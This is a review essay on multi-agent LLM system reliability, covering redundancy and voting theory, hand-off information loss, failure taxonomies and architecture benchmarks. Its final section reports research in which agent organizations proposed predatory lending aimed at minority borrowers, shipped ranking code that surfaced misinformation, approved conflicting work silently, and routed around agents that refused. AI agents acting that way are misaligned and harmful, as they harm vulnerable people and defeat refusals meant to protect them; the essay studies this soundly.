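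Von Neumann's difficulty was the number of parts required. His first construction needs roughly three times as many parts for each additional stage of computation, and by 160 stages it needs more parts than he thought there were electrons in the universe. His second, multiplexing, carries each signal on a bundle of lines and reduces errors after every operation by shuffling the lines and feeding them into voting gates. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, bundles of 1,000 lines still give about a 3% chance of malfunction per operation, but bundles of 10,000 bring it below one in a billion. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run eight hours between errors, which he called impractical for the technology of the time.

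Still, reliability rises steeply with redundancy. Making those bundles 25% larger would make the machine 1,600 times as reliable. As *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) summarizes the theory, redundancy needs to grow only with the logarithm of the circuit's size, provided parts fail rarely enough.

Agent systems avoid much of this overhead because ordinary software can count the votes and almost never miscounts. Counting becomes unreliable again if a language model has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

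### A polyarchy of hierarchies

Sah and Stiglitz reach a similar result by letting any one of several approval chains accept a project, as when an organization splits up one long chain. They call this a polyarchy of hierarchies and compare it loosely to a market economy, in which many firms each have their own chain of command. With $m$ chains of $n$ reviewers each, a project that each reviewer approves with probability $p$ gets through with probability

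$$1-(1-p^n)^m.$$

With two chains of two, the reviewers in the running example accept 87% of good projects and 12% of bad ones, so they improve on a single reviewer in both respects. The organization can then repeat the structure, replacing each reviewer with a group of four.

| Structure | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Most reviews | Average reviews | Value per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
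| One reviewer | 80% | 25% | 1 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Two parallel pairs | 87% | 12% | 4 | 2.4 | 0.375 |
| Applied twice | 94% | 3% | 16 | 5.5 | 0.456 |
| Applied three times | 99% | 0.2% | 64 | 11.7 | 0.493 |

The last two columns assume that half of the projects are good, that gain and loss both equal 1, and that reviewing stops once the outcome is certain. The value leaves out the cost of the reviews and would be 0.5 with perfect screening.

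Sah and Stiglitz explain that the parallel chains replenish the stock of good projects that each chain depletes. For two parallel pairs, the formula $1-(1-p^2)^2$ equals $p$ when $p$ is about 0.62. It is larger than $p$ above that point and smaller below it, so each repetition pushes a probability above 0.62 towards 1 and one below it towards 0. Von Neumann's voting gate, when it works perfectly, does the same with the dividing point at one half.

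The designer must choose $n$ and $m$ so that the dividing point falls between $p_B$ and $p_G$. The lax reviewers approve 90% of good projects and 70% of bad ones. Both rates are above 0.62, the dividing point for two parallel pairs, so that structure raises both, to 96% and 74%. Two chains of three move the dividing point to about 0.85 and accept 93% of good projects and 57% of bad ones. Repeating that structure widens the gap between the two rates.

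With enough repetition, screening therefore becomes nearly perfect no matter how fallible the reviewers are, as long as they do better than chance. Only cost limits how far to go. In the table, each repetition more than doubles the average number of reviews and adds less value than the one before. The first repetition, from one reviewer to two pairs, adds about 0.07 per extra review, the second adds 0.026 and the third adds 0.006. If a review costs 1% of the gain from a good project, only the first two repetitions are worth paying for.

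### Structures between the extremes

A simple majority vote among 15 reviewers would outperform 16 reviewers arranged in nested pairs. It would accept 99.6% of good projects and 1.7% of bad ones, although it would need about ten reviews on average. In *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, Christensen and Knudsen (2010) analyse the full range of structures between hierarchy and polyarchy, and show, with proof, how to construct the most reliable ones for a given number of members. They also apply the method to a bank.

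*Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, a later paper by Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien, explains that an organization combines its members' decisions through logical rules, such as "and" in a hierarchy and "or" in a polyarchy. For example, a project might need approval from reviewer A and from either B or C. With the usual reviewers, this rule accepts 77% of good projects and 11% of bad ones.

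This way of describing an organization shows where a weak member does the most damage, which *How Decisions Can Be Organized* (2013) lists among the questions the approach can answer for managers. If B or C flips a coin instead of reviewing, the value per project at equal stakes falls from 0.33 to 0.28, but if A does, it falls to 0.13. A designer who mixes strong and cheap models should therefore put the strong one in A's position.

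These calculations treat each member's behaviour as fixed. Christensen and colleagues report a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people accepted or rejected images for a payoff. Participants with fixed roles adapted their behaviour to the organization, and put in less effort when they clearly understood how to exploit the arrangement. When the experimenters randomly switched their positions, their behaviour stayed the same. If language models turn out to react similarly to their position, randomizing the order of reviewers would be an easy precaution.

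Another way to save reviews is to pay for an extra opinion only when the first ones conflict. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a version for people working with a machine. A person and a machine judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Let $p_H$ be the probability that a person is right and $p_M$ the probability that the machine is. If all three err independently, the tree is right with probability

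$$p_H^2 + 2p_H(1-p_H)\,p_M.$$

The first term covers cases in which both people would be right, and the second covers cases in which they would differ and the machine's answer decides. If everyone is 80% accurate, the tree is right 89.6% of the time, the same as a majority of three people. But it uses an average of 1.32 human judgments, compared with 2.32 for a majority vote that consults the third person only to break a tie.

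Berger and colleagues tested the tree by recombining existing judgments from six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The designer can also adjust how readily the machine outputs yes. The tree becomes a polyarchy of two people if the machine always outputs yes, and a hierarchy of two people if it always outputs no.

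However, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. If errors are independent and people are 80% accurate, the tree should beat any machine less than 94% accurate. In the rearrest data, the machine was only slightly more accurate than the people, yet the tree was still less accurate than the machine. Judgments were correlated in all six datasets, which left the tree fewer errors to correct. These results support using the tree where a person has to approve every decision, but they are weaker evidence that adding people improves on a good machine.

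### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab that used redundancy with language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests that the paper cites, language models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with many more.

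MAKER asks each agent for a single move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the agent replies with the next move and the resulting position. Several agents answer the same prompt independently, and the system keeps asking until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. It then passes the winning position to the next step. The system discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), because the researchers had found that these often came from confused reasoning.

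Requiring one side to lead by a set margin adds votes when agents disagree, much as the confirmation tree does. In the running example, reviewers who continued until approvals or rejections led by three would accept 98% of good projects and 4% of bad ones, using 5.2 reviews on average. This would yield a higher value per project than the nested pairs, which use 5.5 reviews.

Meyerson and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the right answer, with probability $p$, competes against a single wrong one. The right answer then wins a step with probability

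$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k},$$

and a task of $s$ steps succeeds with that probability raised to the power $s$. If an agent errs once in 1,000 steps, which is about what they measured for replies of normal length, an agent working without votes has practically no chance of completing a million steps. A lead of two gives a 35% chance and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Even if agents erred on one step in ten, a lead of eight would give about 98%.

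The expected cost is approximately

$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{v\,(2p-1)},$$

where $c$ is the cost of one reply and $v$ is the share of replies that the system does not discard. The necessary $k$ grows with the logarithm of $s$, so the total grows as $s\ln s$, only a little faster than the task itself.

This result depends on small steps. If agents get each move right 99% of the time and the target is a 95% chance of completing the whole task correctly, assigning each agent 100 moves instead of one roughly doubles the expected cost. Assigning 1,000 moves multiplies it by about 17,000, because agents very rarely produce the same error-free sequence of that length.

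In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, with $k=3$, and it made all million moves correctly. They chose it after estimating the cost of several models. By those estimates, more expensive reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more.

Meyerson and colleagues describe this as a "multi-agent advantage", a solution that no single agent could produce. This claim is too strong in general, because a single agent that could write and run code would solve the puzzle with a short program. They accept this, but say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan over very many steps. The result is convincing on that narrower question. MAKER also turns one long task into a million short questions, which avoids the cascading errors that Kim and colleagues expect in long tasks.

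### What voting requires of the work

The method needs steps that agents can do separately. In the Towers of Hanoi, an agent needs to know nothing about the earlier work except the current position of the disks and the previous move. In a software project, however, a choice about how to store data may affect hundreds of later steps, and an agent that doesn't know the reason for it may undo it. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the steps and the strategy, and they consider it an open question how many important problems can be divided this finely. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, they also had agents propose ways to divide the problem and vote on them, with promising results.

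Voting also requires answers that the system can compare. MAKER requires exact matches, which works for a disk move but not for a memo, since no two agents will write the same one. Agents can still vote on whether to accept a particular memo, but the result then depends on how well they judge it. When software can check an answer, as it can check a formal proof, one correct attempt is enough without a vote. Ten independent attempts that each have a 20% chance of success will include at least one success 89% of the time.

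Finally, agents must not share the same errors. If a model gives the right answer to a step 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right one 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of eight lowers that to 4%. In a task that allows no mistakes, one such step would probably ruin the result. MAKER avoided this failure, and in a trial on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong in both of two runs. In the full run, however, the first two replies were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding suspicious replies removed some of these shared errors, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models to remove more.

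Von Neumann shuffled the lines in each bundle for the same reason, since without shuffling a machine could preserve and repeat its own mistakes. Agents that read one another's answers before voting lose some of that protection.

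## The case for fewer agents and fewer hand-offs

Gates and votes both add agents to a system, and each new agent receives information about the task through messages that may leave something out. Critics of multi-agent systems argue that these omissions often cause more errors than the added agents remove. They think a single agent with all the information about the task would usually do better for the same money.

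Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, argued for this in a 2025 post titled "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Its example, which Floyd recounts in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, is a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One worker builds the background with its green pipes and another builds the bird. The first produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second produces a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a third agent has to combine them. Giving both workers the full request clears up the misunderstanding, but the pipes and the bird then have different visual styles.

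The first failure occurred because the instructions omitted something the orchestrator knew, so a longer message helped. The second occurred because the user never specified a style, so each worker had to choose one, and no message written beforehand could have told it what the other would choose. A single agent would have drawn the pipes, seen them, and matched the bird to them.

### Agents that reprocess the same evidence

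Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a limit on what any arrangement of agents can achieve. Let $Y$ be the correct answer and $S$ all the evidence that enters the system from outside, including the user's request, retrieved documents and the result of every tool call. The agents exchange messages, and the last one takes an action $A$ at a cost $\ell(A,Y)$. Then

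$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A,Y)] \;\ge\; \inf_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta(S),Y)].$$

The right-hand side is the lowest expected loss that any rule $\delta$ for acting on $S$ can reach. The network can't do better because, whatever the agents tell each other, their final action depends on the truth only through $S$, plus some randomness. For any given evidence, the network's expected loss is therefore an average over the actions it might take, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term.

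A message can lose information about the answer, but it cannot add any that was not in the evidence. Suppose that refusing a genuine invoice costs 1 unit and paying a forged one costs 10. The evidence shows that half of the invoices each have a 95% chance of being genuine, and the other half 55%. A manager who sees the evidence pays the first group and refuses the second, at an expected cost of 0.525 units per invoice. If a worker instead reports both groups as "probably genuine", the manager knows only that each invoice has a 75% chance of being genuine. The manager's best choice is then to refuse them all, which raises the expected cost to 0.75 units per invoice.

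Ao and colleagues also measure this loss for an agent that reports probabilities and pays a logarithmic penalty for being wrong. If $M$ is the message that reaches the final agent, the loss is exactly

$$I(Y;S\mid M),$$

the information about the answer that the evidence contains and the message does not. In the invoice example it is 0.17 bits. Along a chain of agents the losses add up, and none of them can be negative.

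A critic therefore can't lower the limit just by rereading a draft, but it can by running the code or looking something up. For the same reason, a comparison of architectures is unfair if one of them has better tools or more documents.

The theorem assumes that messages never loop back (several rounds of debate count as several stages) and that the agents' randomness carries no information about the answer. These assumptions are mild. It matters more that the theorem compares the system with an ideal decision maker, which has every tool result that any agent obtained and uses it perfectly. Thinking longer would not help this decision maker either, because it adds no evidence. A mathematical problem already contains everything an ideal reasoner needs to solve it, but real models still benefit from working on it. Real models fall well short of the ideal, so several of them can beat one without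 contradicting the theorem. In the running example, the majority of three did so by cancelling some misjudgments, although all three reviewers judged the same project.

Ao and colleagues tested the argument on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own. In a relay, accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. But Ao and colleagues deliberately withheld the question from the later agents, to isolate the information carried by the messages. In the relay of three, the first agent wrote an analysis under instructions not to answer, the second reasoned from that analysis, and the third picked an answer letter based on the second agent's text. Copying the question into every prompt would be easy, so these figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost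 in an ordinary hand-off.

Their tests of new evidence are more useful. Access to Wikipedia didn't help with the same questions (87.2%), presumably because the model already knew most of what it could find there. On questions about fictional entities, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. That is a reason to add the tool, but not necessarily another agent, since a single agent can use it as well.

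### When one agent's context fills up

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) makes a similar argument and tests it on questions that require combining several facts. With equal budgets of reasoning tokens, single agents from three model families matched or beat multi-agent systems. The paper's proof assumes that an agent uses a long context as effectively as a short one. When Tran and Kiela masked or replaced enough of the context, the multi-agent systems performed better.

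Long tasks can put a single agent in a similar position. Everything it has read and written stays in its prompt, and models tend to make more mistakes as the prompt grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this against the risk of handing work over. In their example, an agent reconciles a ledger, and each transaction adds 400 tokens to its context. Its chance of an error rises from about 1% on the first transaction to 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the hundredth. A fresh agent would start from a 300-token summary instead, but each hand-off has about a 2% chance of ruining the task. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers as plausible illustrations. With them, the chance of getting the whole ledger right is as follows.

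| Transactions | One agent | A new agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 16% |

If each hand-off instead had about a 10% chance of ruining the task, the single agent would still be slightly ahead at 20 transactions. Whether dividing the work helps therefore depends on how quickly the model degrades and how much a summary loses, and a developer can measure both. Anchan and Sen measured both for one model on a real ledger task, and predicted that agents handling five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent at 10 transactions. The divided system did better at all three lengths they then tested (20, 50 and 100 transactions), and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They did not test any task short enough to check the predicted crossover.

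However, a fresh context doesn't require a second agent. A single agent can summarize its finished work, drop the details and carry on, with about the same risk of losing something important as in a hand-off. Worse performance in long contexts is therefore a good reason to keep contexts short, but a weaker reason to add managers and specialists.

### What goes wrong in failed runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) provides the most detailed record of multi-agent failures. It draws on 1,642 traces, or full records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven popular frameworks. Expert annotators read about 150 traces and developed a list of 14 failure modes in three groups from what they saw. After they refined the list over several rounds, their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled the full set,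 and on a sample its labels agreed with the experts' at 0.77.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
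| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The proportions have changed fairly little as the collection has grown. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an earlier version, based on just over 200 traces, in which the three groups accounted for 42%, 37% and 21%.

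These data are weaker evidence against multi-agent systems than one might expect, though critics often cite them. Only two of the failure modes, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, strictly require a second agent, and together they make up 2.7% of failures. The four most common modes make up 53%, and all four can occur in an agent working alone. Since the traces come only from multi-agent systems, they can't show how many of these failures the architecture caused.

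The shares of failures also depend on how the builders set up these systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. It argues that repeated steps, lost histories and restarted conversations, which account for 21% of the failures, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

A run can also succeed despite having a failure mode. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own agents, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%.

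Changing the system and running it again gives better evidence of cause. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and adding a check against the task's overall objectives raised it by 15.6. The larger gain came from the added check, which supports the case for reviewers. In one case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence.

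Some errors exist only because of the added structure. The framework AgentVerse begins by having a model recruit a team in a fixed format that the software can read, a step that a single agent doesn't need. *MASLab* (2025) found that formatting errors accounted for between 22% and 57% of AgentVerse's failures, depending on the benchmark. This result was an outlier with a small model from 2024, and newer models are much better at following formats.

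The INSEAD working paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* takes the same 1,642 traces as evidence that agents face the problems of any organization. Organization theorists hold that any group with a common goal has to solve certain problems, whatever its members are made of. The paper reports that the failures sort "almost perfectly" into these problems. This fit makes a century of research on human organizations a reasonable place to look for ideas. It is weaker evidence about what causes the failures, since broad categories can accommodate almost any failure, including those of an agent working alone. The paper leaves open which solutions will work for agents.

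### Five architectures on the same tasks

Only a direct comparison can establish whether a single agent would have done better than a team. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent workers, workers under an orchestrator (centralized), peers who debate (decentralized), and a hybrid of the last two. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, covering web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, fixing software bugs and command-line tasks. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks, leaving 260 combinations of model, system and benchmark. All the systems had the same tools and, in principle, the same budget of reasoning tokens.

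| Architecture | Success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Error amplification | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.466 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 0.370 | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | 0.477 | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralized | 0.463 | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 0.452 | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Three of the four teams performed about as well as a single agent but took roughly four to six times as many turns. The figures for the single agent and the centralized team match the averages for only the first four benchmarks. With the two programming benchmarks included, the averages are about 0.46 for the single agent and 0.44 for the centralized team. The poor result for independent workers is not evidence against voting, because their aggregator only joined the answers.

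Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. In financial analysis, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 0.349 to 0.631, a relative gain of 80.8%. One worker could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed operations, and none needed the others' findings. In Minecraft crafting, independent workers lowered the success rate from 0.568 to 0.170, a relative loss of 70.0%, and every other kind of team also did worse than a single agent. A single agent might look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the object.

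### What the error amplification figures mean

In the study, independent teams fail 18% more tasks than a single agent, and orchestrated teams fail about as many as a single agent. The study's best-known figures are probably 17.2 and 4.4, and people often take the first to mean that independent agents make 17 times as many errors. It can't mean that they fail 17 times as many tasks, because the single agent already fails 53% of them.

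The larger figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's records. This definition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Independent workers never communicate and had no coordination failures in the study's own count of error types, but they have by far the highest amplification.

Kim and colleagues also calculated only one error amplification value for each architecture and applied it to every benchmark. When they used these values, alongside other features of the systems, to predict success rates, the main effect of amplification was close to zero and not statistically significant ($p = 0.658$). This doesn't prove that spreading errors are harmless, because each of the five architectures also has a single value for overhead, message density, redundancy and efficiency, and five architectures are too few to separate the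 effects of five such traits. Architectures with high amplification did tend to do relatively worse on tasks where a single agent does well, and this result held up under a stricter test.

The study's direct count of errors is easier to interpret, and it favors orchestrators. Single agents failed to use something already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 24% for independent workers and 8% under an orchestrator. If hand-offs usually lost more context than they preserved, the orchestrator's figure should have been higher than the single agent's. The results for hybrid teams support the critics more, since coordination failed in 12% of their cases, compared with 2% under an orchestrator.

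### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, because a strong agent leaves fewer errors to correct while the overhead of coordination stays the same. But the 45% figure is much less certain than it looks, because they calculate it by dividing one estimated coefficient by another, and the numerator (0.040) is not distinguishable from zero.

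The second coefficient describes how the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent improves. It is significant in the basic analysis ($p = 0.004$), but not after accounting for correlation between results from the same benchmark ($p = 0.105$). The study calls the threshold its most robust finding because the single agent's success rate remains significant in the stricter analysis. However, that term only confirms that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

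The individual benchmarks fit the threshold only loosely. On bug fixing, where the single agent averaged 52%, every kind of team did worse. But debating peers gained 5.6% on office tasks, where the single agent averaged 63%, and an orchestrator lost 19% on command-line tasks, where the single agent averaged 34%. Each combination on the two programming benchmarks used only 20 tasks, so a single result could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

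### Small budgets and older models

The average budget was 4,800 tokens per trial, or about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent but only about 170 for an orchestrated team. Such a tight limit penalizes any architecture that needs tokens for messages. Token use may not have been matched exactly, though. Orchestrated teams had almost the same success rate as single agents but less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens.

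A small token budget also keeps the single agent's context short, and long contexts are its main weakness. In the ledger example, an agent's context reaches 4,800 tokens by about the tenth transaction, which is roughly when dividing the work starts to help. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about jobs that run for hours and fill a context many times over.

The strongest models in the main experiments were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025 and well behind the best models of late 2026. Kim and colleagues later ran the web research benchmark with three newer models.

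| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

Picking the best of four teams after seeing the results exaggerates the gains, and with only 100 tasks, the three-point gain for GPT-5.2 could easily be due to chance. The gains for the two Gemini models are large enough to suggest that teams can still help better models with this kind of search. The formula from the main experiments predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three models, but it was not the best for any of them.

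Another 2026 comparison, by Jwalapuram and colleagues, found that a team's performance depends heavily on who designs it. As Anchan and Sen summarize it, sampling one agent several times and taking the most common answer beat six automated multi-agent frameworks in almost every case, often at under a tenth of the cost. But on a task with a lot of context, a division of labour designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while the automated frameworks failed. This is good evidence against adding a generic team to any problem, but not against dividing the work in a way designed by someone who understands the task.

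### How developers' advice has changed

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that its orchestrator-worker research system scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on an internal test. Floyd compares this result with Cognition's warning from the same year and argues that the companies were describing different work. One of Anthropic's examples is finding every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Each lookup is independent, whereas the parts of a program have to fit together.

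Anthropic's multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use alone explained about 80% of the variation in performance on one browsing benchmark. Much of the system's gain may therefore come from using more tokens. With a fixed token budget, a single agent might do better. But if the answer is valuable and a single agent would stop long before using that many tokens, a team may still be the practical way to use them.

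Cognition revised its advice in April 2026, in a post titled "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working". It still advises against several agents making changes in parallel, but it now supports designs in which a single agent does all the writing and others contribute ideas or criticism. For example, a reviewer reads the code and flags bugs, or the main agent consults a stronger model on a hard decision. A manager agent can also divide the reading among other agents, as long as it makes the changes itself. This position is closer to the case for reviewers than the title of the first post suggests.

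In *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, Ju (2026) borrows a more general version of the distinction from the theory of distributed computing. A task needs coordination only if new information can overturn conclusions already reached. Finding one more board member doesn't change the rest of the list, but a decision about how the bird looks can make finished scenery wrong. The financial analysis and crafting results fit this rule reasonably well.

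Splitting read-only work among agents is usually safe, but not always. Floyd notes that two research agents can conflict even when neither changes anything, because each has to interpret a vague question separately. An orchestrator can prevent this by specifying what the question means before delegating, if it detects the ambiguity.

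## The case that teams behave worse than their members

The way agents are arranged might change what they are willing to do, as well as how often they fail. The arguments for gates, votes and single agents don't cover this possibility, because they all assume that each agent is trying to do what its builder wants and sometimes fails. Developers align a model, meaning they train it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, but they mostly test it on its own. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that safety properties often don't carry over to groups, so a team can lack a property that all its members have.

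Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to organizations whose members all ran on the same model. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations served the client's commercial aims better but behaved less ethically than the single agents.

### The tasks and the two scores

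Ten of the tasks are consulting jobs in which the most profitable answer would harm somebody. Each imitates a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Agents with roles such as financial analyst or web researcher email each other over several rounds, and a communications director writes the final proposal.

The other two are programming jobs, which a project manager divides among coders. One program recommends news articles and should attract many views while spreading little misinformation. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and should miss few cases while keeping costs down.

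Language models grade each consulting proposal from 1 to 7 on business and on ethics. The business score rewards specific, profitable and fast solutions to the client's problem. The ethics score measures how well the proposal respects principles from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its models to have. The topics of these principles include discrimination, cruelty, privacy and access to health care. The programs don't need this grading because their scores come from the views, misinformation, costs and missed cases they produce.

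In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues describe a consulting task in which a bank wants to raise its lending profits. The bank mentions that its most profitable borrowers are often lower-income households and members of certain minority communities, who keep extending their loans and paying late fees. A single agent refused to target these borrowers and proposed financial health programs instead. An organization of agents running the same model proposed finding customers through low-income zip codes, steering them into automatic refinancing and keeping records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, and the organization scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

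Across all ten consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organizations did, on the original 1 to 7 scale. Single agents also refused more often, and proposals containing a refusal averaged 6.86. When Shen and colleagues excluded every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points. The remaining single-agent proposals averaged 5.75, which implies an average of about 3.5 for the organizations.

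The 2.27 figure may still be too high. The averages imply that single agents refused in more than half of their runs, and they presumably refused the worst requests most often. Their remaining proposals would then come mostly from milder tasks, where scoring well on ethics is easier.

The difference in business scores is harder to interpret. Under the grading instructions, a proposal loses points if it replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one, so a refusal scores high on ethics and low on business. The organizations refused less often, so part of their higher business score reflects the same behavior that lowered their ethics score. The news program gives clearer evidence that they were more effective, since the organizations' versions attracted more views.

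### Losing a constraint by dividing the work

A team can produce a harmful result without any of its members deciding to do harm. In one run of the news task, the documentation listed minimizing the spread of misinformation as a goal, but a different agent wrote ranking code that scored each article mostly by how likely it was to be misinformation and put the highest scores first. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent, and the articles drew 4.1 million views instead of 2.7 million.

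The total is called a "priority score" in the code, and listing the worst articles first would make sense in a queue for human moderators. One coder may have had such a queue in mind, without anyone noticing that the program was using the score to choose what readers see. That would be the same kind of failure as the mismatched bird and pipes in Cognition's example, but with worse consequences.

In another run, the coder responsible for the evaluation script had no instructions about misinformation and devised a strategy that maximized it. The coder asked the ranking agent for approval. The ranking agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work without comparing it with their own.

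A limit on misinformation applies to the finished list of articles, so a coder can complete a module perfectly without encountering it. If the manager leaves the limit out of the instructions, the tests are likely to omit it too, and a gate that relies on those tests will not enforce it. In the consulting tasks, agents working on financial projections or web searches likewise focused on their own parts, and only some of the other agents considered what the whole proposal would do.

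### When refusals don't stop the work

Some agents in the consulting organizations objected, but the others often ignored their emails or stopped writing to them, and passed material among themselves instead. The work could therefore continue without the agents who refused, whereas it stops when a single agent working alone refuses.

In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, a harmful request is a bad project and a refusal is a rejection. An organization that works around refusals is a polyarchy, because it needs only one willing member to proceed. If each of 11 agents independently refuses 90% of the time, at least one complies in $1-0.9^{11}$, or 69%, of cases, compared with 10% for a single agent. If a majority had to be willing, the work would go ahead in about 0.03% of cases.

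Copies of one model probably don't refuse independently. If all 11 refused exactly the same requests, the team would comply 10% of the time, just like a single agent. But dividing the work makes compliance more likely, because an agent that sees only a harmless-looking part of a request has little reason to refuse it. If one of the 11 is in that position and refuses only 20% of the time, while the others refuse independently 90% of the time, the chance that at least one agent complies rises to 93%.

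The calculation also assumes that the communications director writes up whatever it receives. If the director independently refused 90% of the time, and at least one of the other ten agents also had to comply, the organization would comply in only 6.5% of cases, less often than a single agent. In practice, the director was less likely to refuse than an agent working alone, probably because most of its material came from agents that had already complied.

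When one agent suggested something unethical, the others often kept the suggestion and added caveats or compliance measures rather than refusing outright. Shen and colleagues attribute this to training models to be helpful, which leads agents to accommodate one another's requests. A single agent given the same task changed the plan instead.

These explanations come mainly from reading transcripts, which show that agents dropped constraints and bypassed objectors, but not how much of the gap each behaviour causes.

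### Structure, connections and models

To test whether an organization's structure matters, Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting organizations with 3 to 16 agents, varying the roles, the connections between agents and the overall structure, which could be hierarchical, hub-and-spoke, flat or random. Neither the structure nor the connections made much difference, though hierarchies and hub-and-spoke designs scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. One might expect structure to matter more if objectors fail because others can work around them.

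The share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered more. A larger share raised the business score and lowered the ethics score. Mixing agents told to do so with agents that were not worked poorly. For every mixed organization, another organization did at least as well on both scores and better on one. A few agents told to ignore ethics lowered the ethics score without a proportionate gain for the client.

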